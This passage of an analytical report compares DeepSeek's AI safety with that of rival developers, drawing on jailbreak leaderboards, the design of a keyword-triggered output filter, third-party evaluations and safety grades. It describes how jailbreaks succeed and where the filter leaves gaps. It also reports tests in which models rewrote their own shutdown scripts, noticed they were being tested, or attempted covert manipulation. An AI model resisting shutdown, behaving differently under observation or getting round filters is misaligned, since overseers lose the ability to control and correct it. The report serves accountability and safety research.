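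The best test of whether such spending works comes from FAR.AI, which also ran the attacks on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In July 2026 it launched a ranking of safeguards, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and other weapons. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the jailbreak worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

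| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found, more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found, more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

A simplified version of the calculation makes it clearer what these prices mean. Suppose that each attempt costs *c* dollars and that a share *p* of attempts produces a universal jailbreak. The attacker can then expect to spend

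*C* = *c*/*p*

before finding one. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 200 works, the price is $200. When a tester makes *N* attempts and none of them works, *p* may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be more than about 3/*N*. The expected cost is then at least *cN*/3, or a third of what the tester has already spent. FAR.AI's own formula may well be different, but the $14,000 figure is the same kind of number. It is a lower limit that depends on how long the testers kept trying, and the true price could be far higher.

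### How far the leaderboard can be trusted

FAR.AI describes its results as a lower bound on the models' vulnerability because it tested only a sample of known attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices apply only to someone using FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

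A jailbreak that works on 70 per cent of requests is below the threshold for "universal", but it would still be very useful to an attacker. A model with many such jailbreaks could rank the same as a model that has none. A safeguard that blocks nearly everything would also do well, because the headline price doesn't include a penalty for over-refusal.

The results are already somewhat dated. ChatGPT switched to an updated version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, eight days after FAR.AI published them, according to OpenAI's notes on the August updates, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, continued to use the July version. FAR.AI's announcement includes no response from Google, so it is unknown whether the company disputes the finding or has fixed the weaknesses.

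An earlier study, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), tested five language models against a range of jailbreaks and found the same models at the top and bottom. GPT-5.2 was the most robust, staying safe 82 per cent of the time in the worst case, compared with 12 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro ranked below GPT-5.2.

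Gemini 3 Pro did much better in Tong and colleagues' test than in FAR.AI's, probably because Tong and colleagues averaged over five attack methods, whereas FAR.AI looked for any method that worked reliably.

FAR.AI left DeepSeek out of the leaderboard, but its separate test of V4 Pro allows a crude estimate of where the model would rank. If the tester's time is worth $100 an hour, the three attacks cost $25, $75 and $250. That would put V4 Pro near Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and far below the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The tests used different methods and thresholds, so the exact order means little. But on this evidence DeepSeek's safeguards aren't uniquely weak, since a much richer American company has a model that is almost as cheap to break.

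### Do larger budgets produce stronger safeguards?

A company's wealth doesn't determine how strong its safeguards are. Google has more money than OpenAI or Anthropic and decades of experience in security, yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than a fortieth as much to jailbreak as their models. If money were the main constraint, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have been among the hardest models to jailbreak.

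FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. This is plausible, and OpenAI's 700,000 hours of searching fit that explanation. But FAR.AI doesn't report how much the companies spent on safeguards, and four models would be too few to measure the effect of spending even if it did. Better methods or stricter priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic could also explain the ranking.

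FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found is of a known type and that some other developer already uses a defence against it. It concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That is probably true for Google, which could afford any of these defences. The choice is harder for a smaller developer, which may not have the staff to build and maintain them. A latecomer can copy what others have published, so it should need to spend less than OpenAI did.

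FAR.AI tested each model with all its safeguards, including any filters, so the leaderboard can't show how much of OpenAI's lead comes from safety tuning. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol without its external safeguards was about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5, and that those safeguards accounted for most of the release's improvement. Later, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals.

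## Does the safety gap lie in the model or in the filters around it?

The gap lies partly in the model and partly in the filters. R1's refusals were weak, but DeepSeek's external filter made up for much of this on its own service. In DeepSeek's tests, the filtered R1 gave unsafe answers to jailbroken questions less often than o1 did. People who download R1 get the model without the filter, so they rely on its refusals alone unless they add other safeguards.

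### How DeepSeek's filter works

After each turn of a conversation, software checks the user's message against a list of words common in discussions of safety and ethics. If the message contains none of them, the reply stands. Otherwise, the software sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the reply breaks any of eleven written standards. The service uses that judgment to decide whether to withdraw the reply. Guo and colleagues say they chose V3 to balance effectiveness and efficiency.

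Under its instructions, V3 must analyse the reply before listing the standards it breaks. V3 must also look for signs that the user has manipulated the model, and treat harmful content as a violation even if it comes with a disclaimer. That should catch replies that warn about a danger and then supply the details.

Most of the standards cover obvious subjects such as crime, self-harm, hatred and false medical advice. Others have less to do with danger, such as the rules that replies must comply with "relevant local policies" and must not explain how to get around network restrictions. The filter can therefore remove a reply that most people outside China would consider harmless.

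The word list saves money because V3 reviews only the conversations that match it. But the software checks only the user's message against the list, so a harmful reply to an innocent-looking message gets no review.

### What the filter changes

Guo and colleagues asked their plain and jailbroken questions with the filter on and off. Withdrawn replies count as refusals, and the safe answers are whatever remains.

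| Model and questions | Unsafe | Refused | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, plain, bare model | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1, plain, with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| R1, jailbreaks, bare model | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1, jailbreaks, with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| V3, plain, bare model | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| V3, plain, with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
| V3, jailbreaks, bare model | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
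| V3, jailbreaks, with filter | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |

The filter stopped about 95 per cent of R1's unsafe answers to jailbroken questions but only about 66 per cent of its unsafe answers to plain ones. As a result, the filtered R1 was, surprisingly, safer on jailbroken questions than on plain ones.

A little algebra narrows down the reasons. Let *u* be the share of answers that are unsafe without the filter, *k* the share of those that the word list flags, and *v* the share of flagged ones that V3 rejects. The share of unsafe answers that reaches users is then

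*u* × (1 − *kv*)

For jailbreaks, *kv* is about 0.95, so neither stage can have missed more than about 5 per cent of the unsafe answers that reached it. For plain questions, *kv* is about 0.66, and the figures don't show which stage missed the other third. The jailbroken prompts contain the same questions, and so all the same keywords and perhaps some extra ones. The unsafe answers that jailbreaks produce may also be more blatant and so easier for V3 to recognise.

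The filter also blocks some safe answers. On plain questions, it reduced unsafe answers by 16.7 points and safe ones by 5 points, replacing both with refusals. So nearly a quarter of the replies it withdrew were safe, according to DeepSeek's own judge. These questions were all on sensitive subjects, and ordinary users would probably lose far fewer answers, because a request for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to match the filter's list. The effect on harmless requests that sound dangerous is unknown, because DeepSeek gives only one score for R1 on XSTest, the over-refusal test, and doesn't compare results with and without the filter.

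The V3 rows suggest that the quality of the model still matters behind a filter. Under jailbreaks, the filter cut the difference in unsafe answers between R1 and V3 from about 50 percentage points to 2. But the filter only removes unsafe answers and doesn't replace them with safe ones. With the filter on, V3 still answered half of the jailbroken questions safely, while R1 answered only 8 per cent safely.

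With its filter on, R1 behaves much like o1. Under jailbreaks, o1 gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of prompts and safe answers to about 8 per cent, and refused the rest. Guo and colleagues conclude that both reasoning models depend more on filters than the ordinary chat models do. For o1 this is a guess, because they could test it only as part of OpenAI's whole service.

Two of DeepSeek's other results make the filter look better than it is. On HarmBench, the filter raised R1's score from 35.0 to 89.3, above o1's 84.0. But Guo and colleagues counted every blocked request as a safe response, so blocking could never lower R1's score. In the 50-language test, the filter raised R1's score from 74.2 to 85.9 per cent. A refusal earned four points out of five in that test, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 80 per cent, still higher than R1 without the filter.

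Under the same scoring, the filter improved R1's results by about 12 points on the original Chinese and English questions, and by almost exactly as much across the 50 languages. So it seems to work about as well in other languages, which is surprising for a system that begins with a list of words.

DeepSeek wrote both the filter and the test, so its word list may work better on its own questions than on other people's. FAR.AI's 2026 attacks on V4 Pro went through DeepSeek's official API and nearly always succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.3 per cent failure rate in DeepSeek's test. DeepSeek may filter its API less strictly than its app, or it may have changed the filter since R1. FAR.AI's attacks were also probably stronger than a random selection of ready-made jailbreaks. The 4.3 per cent figure is best taken as a measure of how well the filter stops ordinary jailbreaks, and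 is weak evidence of how well it would stop a skilled attacker.

### Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro

Concordia AI's assessment of November 2026 is a better guide to how safe DeepSeek's newer models are with and without filters. DeepSeek paid a fee fixed in advance and had no say in the tests or findings. These terms support an independent assessment, although a consultancy that hopes for more commissions may still have some reason to be lenient. Stan reports that DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

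Concordia compared the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released on 13 August with the April version, two other Chinese models (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it ran 36 evaluations: 16 of capabilities, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack.

V4 Pro trailed the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas of dangerous capability that Concordia examined. In cybersecurity, it could help someone find and exploit software weaknesses, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Le Monde Informatique reports that it struggled most with attacks that need many steps over a long period. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with tasks such as troubleshooting lab work, though this doesn't establish that it could assist with every stage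 of making a weapon. It knew a lot of chemistry but did not lead the models tested.

The fourth area was harmful manipulation. V4 Pro's attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely than the other models.

Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. External filters (Concordia calls them guardrails) raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The smallest loss and the smallest gain may come from different areas, but every area lost about 40 points or more. If those losses were measured without filters, the 18.2-point gain made up less than half of the loss in the area where filters helped least.

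This result is much weaker than the 95 per cent reduction DeepSeek reported for R1. The two measures differ, and an attacker who adapts is harder to stop than a fixed set of jailbreaks. Even so, Concordia found that V4 Pro with its filters was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, and much safer than the April version.

Concordia also tested loss of control, the fifth area. V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. In the relevant cases, however, it rewrote its shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. None of the eleven standards in R1's filter covers an agent that tampers with its own shutdown, so presumably V4 Pro's filters either cover more than R1's did or blocked some of these runs for another reason.

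The 40 per cent figure is close to the 39 per cent that Fangcun AI reported for V4.1 Flash in October. According to Reuters, Fangcun received no funding, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, so serious resistance to shutdown has appeared both in a test that DeepSeek paid for and in one that it didn't. The models and tests differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Fangcun also used DeepSeek's public API, and if that API has filters, Concordia's 12 per cent is the fairer comparison.

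Both groups warn that the models often seemed to notice they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently in a standard test of resistance to shutdown and advises caution about the results. A model that notices a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle and disable it more readily, so the direction of the error isn't clear. The drop from 40 to 12 per cent is probably more trustworthy than either figure alone, provided the model noticed the tests about equally often with and without filters.

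### Copies without a filter

A company that hosts a closed model chooses the filters for all its users and can change them quickly. DeepSeek has this control only over its own service, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes jailbreaks a more severe problem for open-weight models. They advise developers who build services on R1 to add a similar filter. Their paper includes the full instructions for V3, which developers can copy and adapt, but not the word list.

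TechRepublic reports that the US government's CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers for its 2025 evaluation, so R1-0528's 94 per cent compliance rate describes the bare model. Someone using DeepSeek's app at the time might have seen very different results. But testing the bare model was reasonable, because that is what a business or a criminal gets by downloading it.

A business that wants a safe product can install a filter, but a criminal has no reason to. Stronger safety tuning wouldn't stop a determined criminal either. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusory Safety* that further fine-tuning can remove nearly all refusals from both open and closed models. The developer of a closed model can at least restrict its fine-tuning service, but DeepSeek can't restrict or recall a downloaded copy.

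For open weights, safety tuning mainly protects against casual misuse and careless deployment by companies that run the model as released. This still matters a lot, because those companies have no other protection. A capable criminal is limited by what the model can do rather than by its safety tuning, so a developer's most important safety decision may be whether to release the weights.

DeepSeek recently drew up rules for this decision. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a risk policy that treats its hosted service and its downloadable weights as separate releases, each with its own approval. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how it works. Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek would remove the external filters and test the model for risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. It would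 then rate the model in each area:

| Level | Capability in the area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval, and analysis that shows a documented margin of safety |

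The policy addresses the right problem because it has DeepSeek assess the model in the form that people will download. One weakness is that its lowest level, L1, depends on what other companies have released. If a rival published a dangerous model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one under standard procedures. The weaker model would add little risk if criminals already had the stronger one, unless it was much cheaper or easier to run, and DeepSeek's models are often popular because they are cheap.

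ChinaTechNews also points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders would therefore have trouble checking whether a model's rating was justified.

It is also unclear whether the policy is in force. The document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Copies remained on social media.

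### What a filter costs, and who pays

Guo and colleagues don't give a running cost for DeepSeek's filter, but a rough estimate is possible. If the word list flags a share *f* of conversations, the average cost of review per conversation is

*C* = *f* × (*n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of tokens that the reviewing model reads and writes, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices per token. The instructions for V3 come to roughly 1,000 tokens. Suppose that the conversation adds another 1,000 and the verdict takes 200. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, lists V4 Pro at $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written. At those prices, one review costs about a third of a cent.

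The word list makes a large difference to the total. A reasoning model's reply might run to 2,000 tokens with its chain of thought, which would cost about 0.8 cents at the same prices. Reviewing every reply would therefore add more than 40 per cent to the cost of writing it. If the list flags one conversation in twenty, review adds only about 2 per cent. (The one in twenty is an assumption, and DeepSeek's own costs must be lower than its list prices if it makes a profit.)

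A service with 10 million conversations a day would then spend about $1,700 a day on review. It would take just over four days to spend $7,000, the rough estimate given earlier for the computation in R1's harmlessness RL. In a year it would spend about $630,000, more than twice the reported computing bill for post-training R1 and R1-Zero together. A filter is therefore unlikely to save computation for a popular service, because its cost grows with every conversation, while harmlessness training is a one-off expense.

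DeepSeek had other reasons to rely on a filter. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't lower the model's scores in mathematics or programming. It also avoids the reward hacking that led DeepSeek to stop preference training after 400 steps. When the company finds a new kind of harmful request, it can rewrite one of the filter's standards in an afternoon instead of collecting new data and retraining the model. OpenAI and Google also use external filters, in addition to safety tuning.

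A company that runs R1 itself and handles 10,000 conversations a day would pay only about $630 a year for reviews at the same prices. Its main expense would be the staff who compile a word list, adapt the standards, check the mistakes and keep everything up to date. Every company that deploys the model has to repeat this work, whereas DeepSeek could improve the safety tuning once and include the result in every download.

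Relying on filters for downloaded models therefore moves the cost to whoever deploys them. The total cost probably rises too, since a hundred companies may each build a similar filter. Some companies won't build one, particularly if they chose R1 because it was cheap, and their customers will use the model without a filter.

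## Did DeepSeek put performance before safety?

DeepSeek probably gave safety a low priority, at least for the bare models that people download. There is little evidence that it knowingly gave up safety for higher scores, and even less that cheap training forced it to. Critics often failed to separate these accusations, and several of those critics compete with DeepSeek or sell protection against models like R1.

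### The critics and their interests

The best-known accusation is Cisco's statement that cost-efficient methods "may have compromised" R1's safety. Later in the same post, Cisco's researchers wrote without hedging that R1's small training budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security". DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, went further in remarks to WIRED. According to TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, he said the 100 per cent attack success rate "tells you that there's a trade-off" and that DeepSeek's investment had "perhaps not gone into" thinking through safety. An attack success rate can't establish what the company prioritised, because a developer can try hard to make a model safe and still fail.

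Cisco had a commercial interest, as its researchers compared their method to the one in the company's AI Defense product and urged businesses to buy third-party guardrails. Earlier that week, Kela, a cybercrime intelligence firm, had called R1 "significantly more vulnerable" than ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Alex Polyakov, who runs the security firm Adversa AI, told WIRED that many jailbreaks that worked on R1 had been public for years. But he also called DeepSeek "just another example of how every model can be broken" (quoted in Futurism).

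The most prominent critic was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a competitor. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever", but he gave no scores. He also said he didn't think current models were dangerous in this way, though they might be by the following year.

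In the same interview, Amodei argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, so an alarming account of DeepSeek helped his case. Chinese commentators noticed this, and one of them, translated from WeChat in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, agreed that AI safety matters but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

Such interests are a good reason to check the critics' findings. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test largely confirms them, since the bare R1 also did far worse than o1 on it.

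### Three separate charges

There is therefore good evidence that R1 was less safe than its American rivals, at least under jailbreaks. In written answers to the U.S. Congress (2025), a witness whose organisation had assessed R1 also reported that it "rarely refused" questions about dangerous national security subjects, compared with American models. "No blocks whatsoever" may be accurate for specialist biology, but it is too strong in general, because DeepSeek found that R1 answered 69 per cent of plain questions safely and refused a few more.

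The claim that cheap training made R1 unsafe is much weaker. Cisco blamed RL, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. But OpenAI's o1 also learned through RL and writes a chain of thought, and it resisted most of the same attacks. Cisco says DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from R1, so distillation can't have made R1 itself less safe.

Some people at OpenAI suspected a different kind of distillation, in which DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American. The company acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which contains a lot of AI-generated text.

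Cisco's researchers also wrongly described R1's RL as rewarding accurate intermediate steps as well as final answers, whereas DeepSeek's rule-based rewards for correctness depended on the final answer. They seem to have reasoned from a general idea of how such models work, without testing which part of R1's training had affected its refusals.

Amodei didn't blame low cost. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold every year, and that DeepSeek was following the same trend as everyone else. If he is right, American companies make similar savings, and low cost alone can't explain why DeepSeek's model was so much easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek wrote in January 2025 that post-training can "align with social values" with relatively little computation, which fits the rough estimate of $7,000 for R1's harmlessness RL.

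DeepSeek *chose* a less safe model only if it knew about the weakness, could have reduced it and preferred to work on something else. It could probably have reduced the weakness, since later researchers made its distilled models much safer with about 1,000 examples. DeepSeek also kept preference training short after seeing coding scores fall, which is some indirect evidence that it had other priorities. It is harder to establish what the company knew when it released R1.

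### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

DeepSeek published the first version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* alongside the model in January 2025. The paper's summary of results covers mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, creative writing and long documents, but no safety tests. Its table of contents lists a section on unsuccessful attempts but none on safety. People who downloaded the weights had to test for themselves how R1 behaved under attack, as Cisco did that month.

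The version in *Nature* that September was much fuller. R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek added details about the model's training data and safety in response to the referees. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, called this "a very welcome precedent" and said that without such openness it is very hard to judge whether these systems pose risks. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said other firms should do the same.

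If DeepSeek ran the jailbreak tests in that paper's safety report before January, it released R1 knowing that the bare model gave unsafe answers to most jailbroken questions, and did not disclose this for eight months. If it ran them later, it released the weights without knowing this.

DeepSeek compared R1's safety with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so it must have run at least part of the comparison after R1 was public. This suggests that DeepSeek more likely didn't know about R1's safety problems at release than hid them, although it may have run earlier tests that it never published. Not knowing is a weak excuse, because Cisco's whole test cost less than $50.

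DeepSeek's openness has varied a lot since then:

| Date | Document | Information about safety |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | First R1 paper | No safety tests in the summary of results |
| September 2025 | R1 paper in *Nature* | Safety data, training settings, test results and the filter's instructions |
| Spring 2026 | V4 technical report | No safety data or tests in the sections on post-training and evaluation |
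| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash technical report | No section on safety |
| November 2026 | Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro | Results in five areas of risk, with and without filters |
| December 2026 | Summary of a risk policy | Conditions for releasing weights, but off DeepSeek's website by the next day |

DeepSeek disclosed the most about safety when outsiders were involved. Referees prompted some of the safety detail in *Nature*, and Concordia AI designed and interpreted its own tests. In its technical reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek went back to describing what the models could do. Still, nobody appears to have forced the company to submit R1 to a journal or to pay for an assessment that it couldn't veto. Both choices suggest that it cared at least somewhat about safety, although concern for its reputation could also explain them.

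DeepSeek has said little directly to its critics. Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* that the company did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about Cisco's findings. It also did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Fangcun AI's tests in October 2026. Its fullest public answer is still the R1 paper, in which it is fairly candid about the bare model's weaknesses, but the paper came out after millions of downloads.

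### A known jailbreak in a new model

The best evidence that safety remained a low priority is that the old V3.2 jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released more than a year after Cisco's test. Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI concluded that any updates DeepSeek had made to the model's safeguards had failed to address a weakness that was already public.

Open weights don't excuse this, because V4 Pro was a new model and DeepSeek could have tested the old jailbreak on it before release. The company could also have blocked the jailbreak's known text at its own API without changing the model.

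DeepSeek seems to have neglected safety more than traded it for performance. Blocking a known jailbreak at the API would have cost almost nothing and wouldn't have lowered V4 Pro's mathematics scores. The block wouldn't have made the model safe, since attackers can reword the text, but a company attentive to safety would probably have added it.

DeepSeek seems to have paid more attention to safety later in the year. Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April version, though still weak against adaptive attacks. It isn't clear whether FAR.AI's findings, published in May, contributed to the improvement.

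### Open release, haste, staff and politics

R1's weak safety could also have several explanations other than DeepSeek putting performance first. One is its decision to release the weights. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises that users can alter the model's safety mechanisms as well as its functions. A developer that expects this may see little point in perfecting those mechanisms. A reader commenting on Cisco's post made a similar argument, suggesting that many application developers would prefer a model with fewer guardrails.

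Meta's Llama 3.1, another open-weight model, also did badly in Cisco's test, failing 96 per cent of the time. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how AI agents behave. Open release makes safeguards easy to remove, but it doesn't prevent developers from building strong ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 was far harder to jailbreak than R1 in DeepSeek's own test, and OpenAI's open-weight models also did well in a later ranking.

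DeepSeek plausibly rushed R1's release, but there is no direct evidence that it did. If haste alone explained R1's weak safety, later models should have been much harder to jailbreak. R1-0528 came out four months later and was still easy to jailbreak, as was V4 Pro a year after that. DeepSeek could have rushed every release, but that would be a policy, which again raises the question of whether it put performance before safety.

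Much the same applies to a small staff. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have said how many people work on safety. A shortage of safety staff would explain why it relied on model-generated judgements and on a filter that one team can update quickly. It would not easily explain why a company with time to collect 2,232 jailbreak instructions for the R1 safety report left a publicly known one working on V4 Pro. DeepSeek also decides how many of its employees to assign to safety.

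Chinese regulation is a more interesting possibility. Dyos notes that a document from a Chinese standards committee requires DeepSeek's service to comply with "core socialist values". If officials mainly check political answers, a company might focus on those and neglect requests about weapons or fraud. DeepSeek's chatbot deflected a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. But a trivial change to a related request produced an accurate answer, so the political controls weren't especially strong.

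Most of the standards in R1's filter concern ordinary harms, so they don't suggest that most of the effort went to politics. Regulation may have influenced what DeepSeek worked on, but it didn't prevent Alibaba, which also works under Chinese rules, from training a model that resisted jailbreaks much better.

### OpenAI and Google by the same standard

OpenAI has faced a more direct accusation than DeepSeek. Jan Leike, who led its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, 2024). According to Silicon Republic, he also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to security,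 monitoring and preparing for the next generations of models.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a joint post that the company had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he too went to a competitor, but he had made the criticism before he joined.

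Leike knew how OpenAI divided its resources, while Cisco and Amodei could only guess how DeepSeek divided its own. But Leike's complaint was mainly about research for future systems, so it is little evidence of how readily OpenAI's products refused harmful requests.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and people involved said the work was less thorough and had too few resources. Sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". A former technical employee also objected to testing unfinished versions of a model and releasing a later one.

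OpenAI replied that the versions it tested were nearly identical to those it released, and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could well justify a shorter schedule, but probably not cutting tests that depend on outside experts from months to days. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra also show that two versions of a model can differ a lot in what they refuse.

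Even so, OpenAI's models remained much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. Test results alone are poor evidence of what either company intended, because a model can be comparatively robust even if its developer skimped on testing, or weak even if its developer meant well.

Google's lapse concerned disclosure. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group. Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not issued a model card because it considered the release "experimental". Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that Google had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

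In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that they asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access to a model. Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google told TIME that it had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it.

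The lawmakers' definition is the sensible one, because calling a model experimental doesn't protect anyone who uses it. It would also rule out the defence some readers offered under Cisco's post, that R1 was only a research model. Under the lawmakers' definition, Google published its first safety information after three weeks and DeepSeek published its test results after eight months. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

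### The latest safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the most systematic comparison of the three companies' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published these grades in July:

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | F |
| Current harms | C | C | D− |
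| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | C− | F |
| Information sharing | B− | B− | D− |
| **Overall** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** | **F (0.47)** |

Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, though each graded only the areas that matched their expertise. They could give the indicators within an area whatever weight they liked. The institute converted letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each area. The overall score is the plain average of the six areas:

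*S* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*₆) / 6

A company gets a letter grade only if its score reaches that grade's minimum, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its score may have dropped very little. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the same two editions, but its score was still slightly higher than the 0.37 it received in the previous summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

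Only the "current harms" area includes scores on safety benchmarks, and it also covers subjects such as privacy, watermarking and military use. The other five areas concern what companies assess, plan, publish and promise. If DeepSeek matched OpenAI on current harms and changed nothing else, its score there would rise by less than 1.6 points. That would add less than 0.27 to its average and bring it to about 0.74 at most, a D−. DeepSeek's low grade therefore largely reflects its governance and lack of disclosure, and isn't a measure of how easily people can jailbreak its models.

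The reviewers often couldn't tell poor transparency from poor practice because, as the institute acknowledges, companies control what they disclose. DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. The institute also found that DeepSeek had no published safety framework and no clear channel for whistleblowers. Without such a channel, the lack of a public critic like Leike at DeepSeek is weak evidence that its staff are content.

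In the index, Alibaba and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models under Chinese rules, each got a C− for current harms, a full letter grade above DeepSeek's D−. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral failed overall along with DeepSeek, so poor safety practice isn't limited to China.

The reviewers also criticized the leading companies, finding that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The institute recommended that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and noted it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

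The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so DeepSeek's grade doesn't reflect Concordia's assessment or the risk policy. The policy could improve the company's marks for safety frameworks if DeepSeek republishes and follows it.
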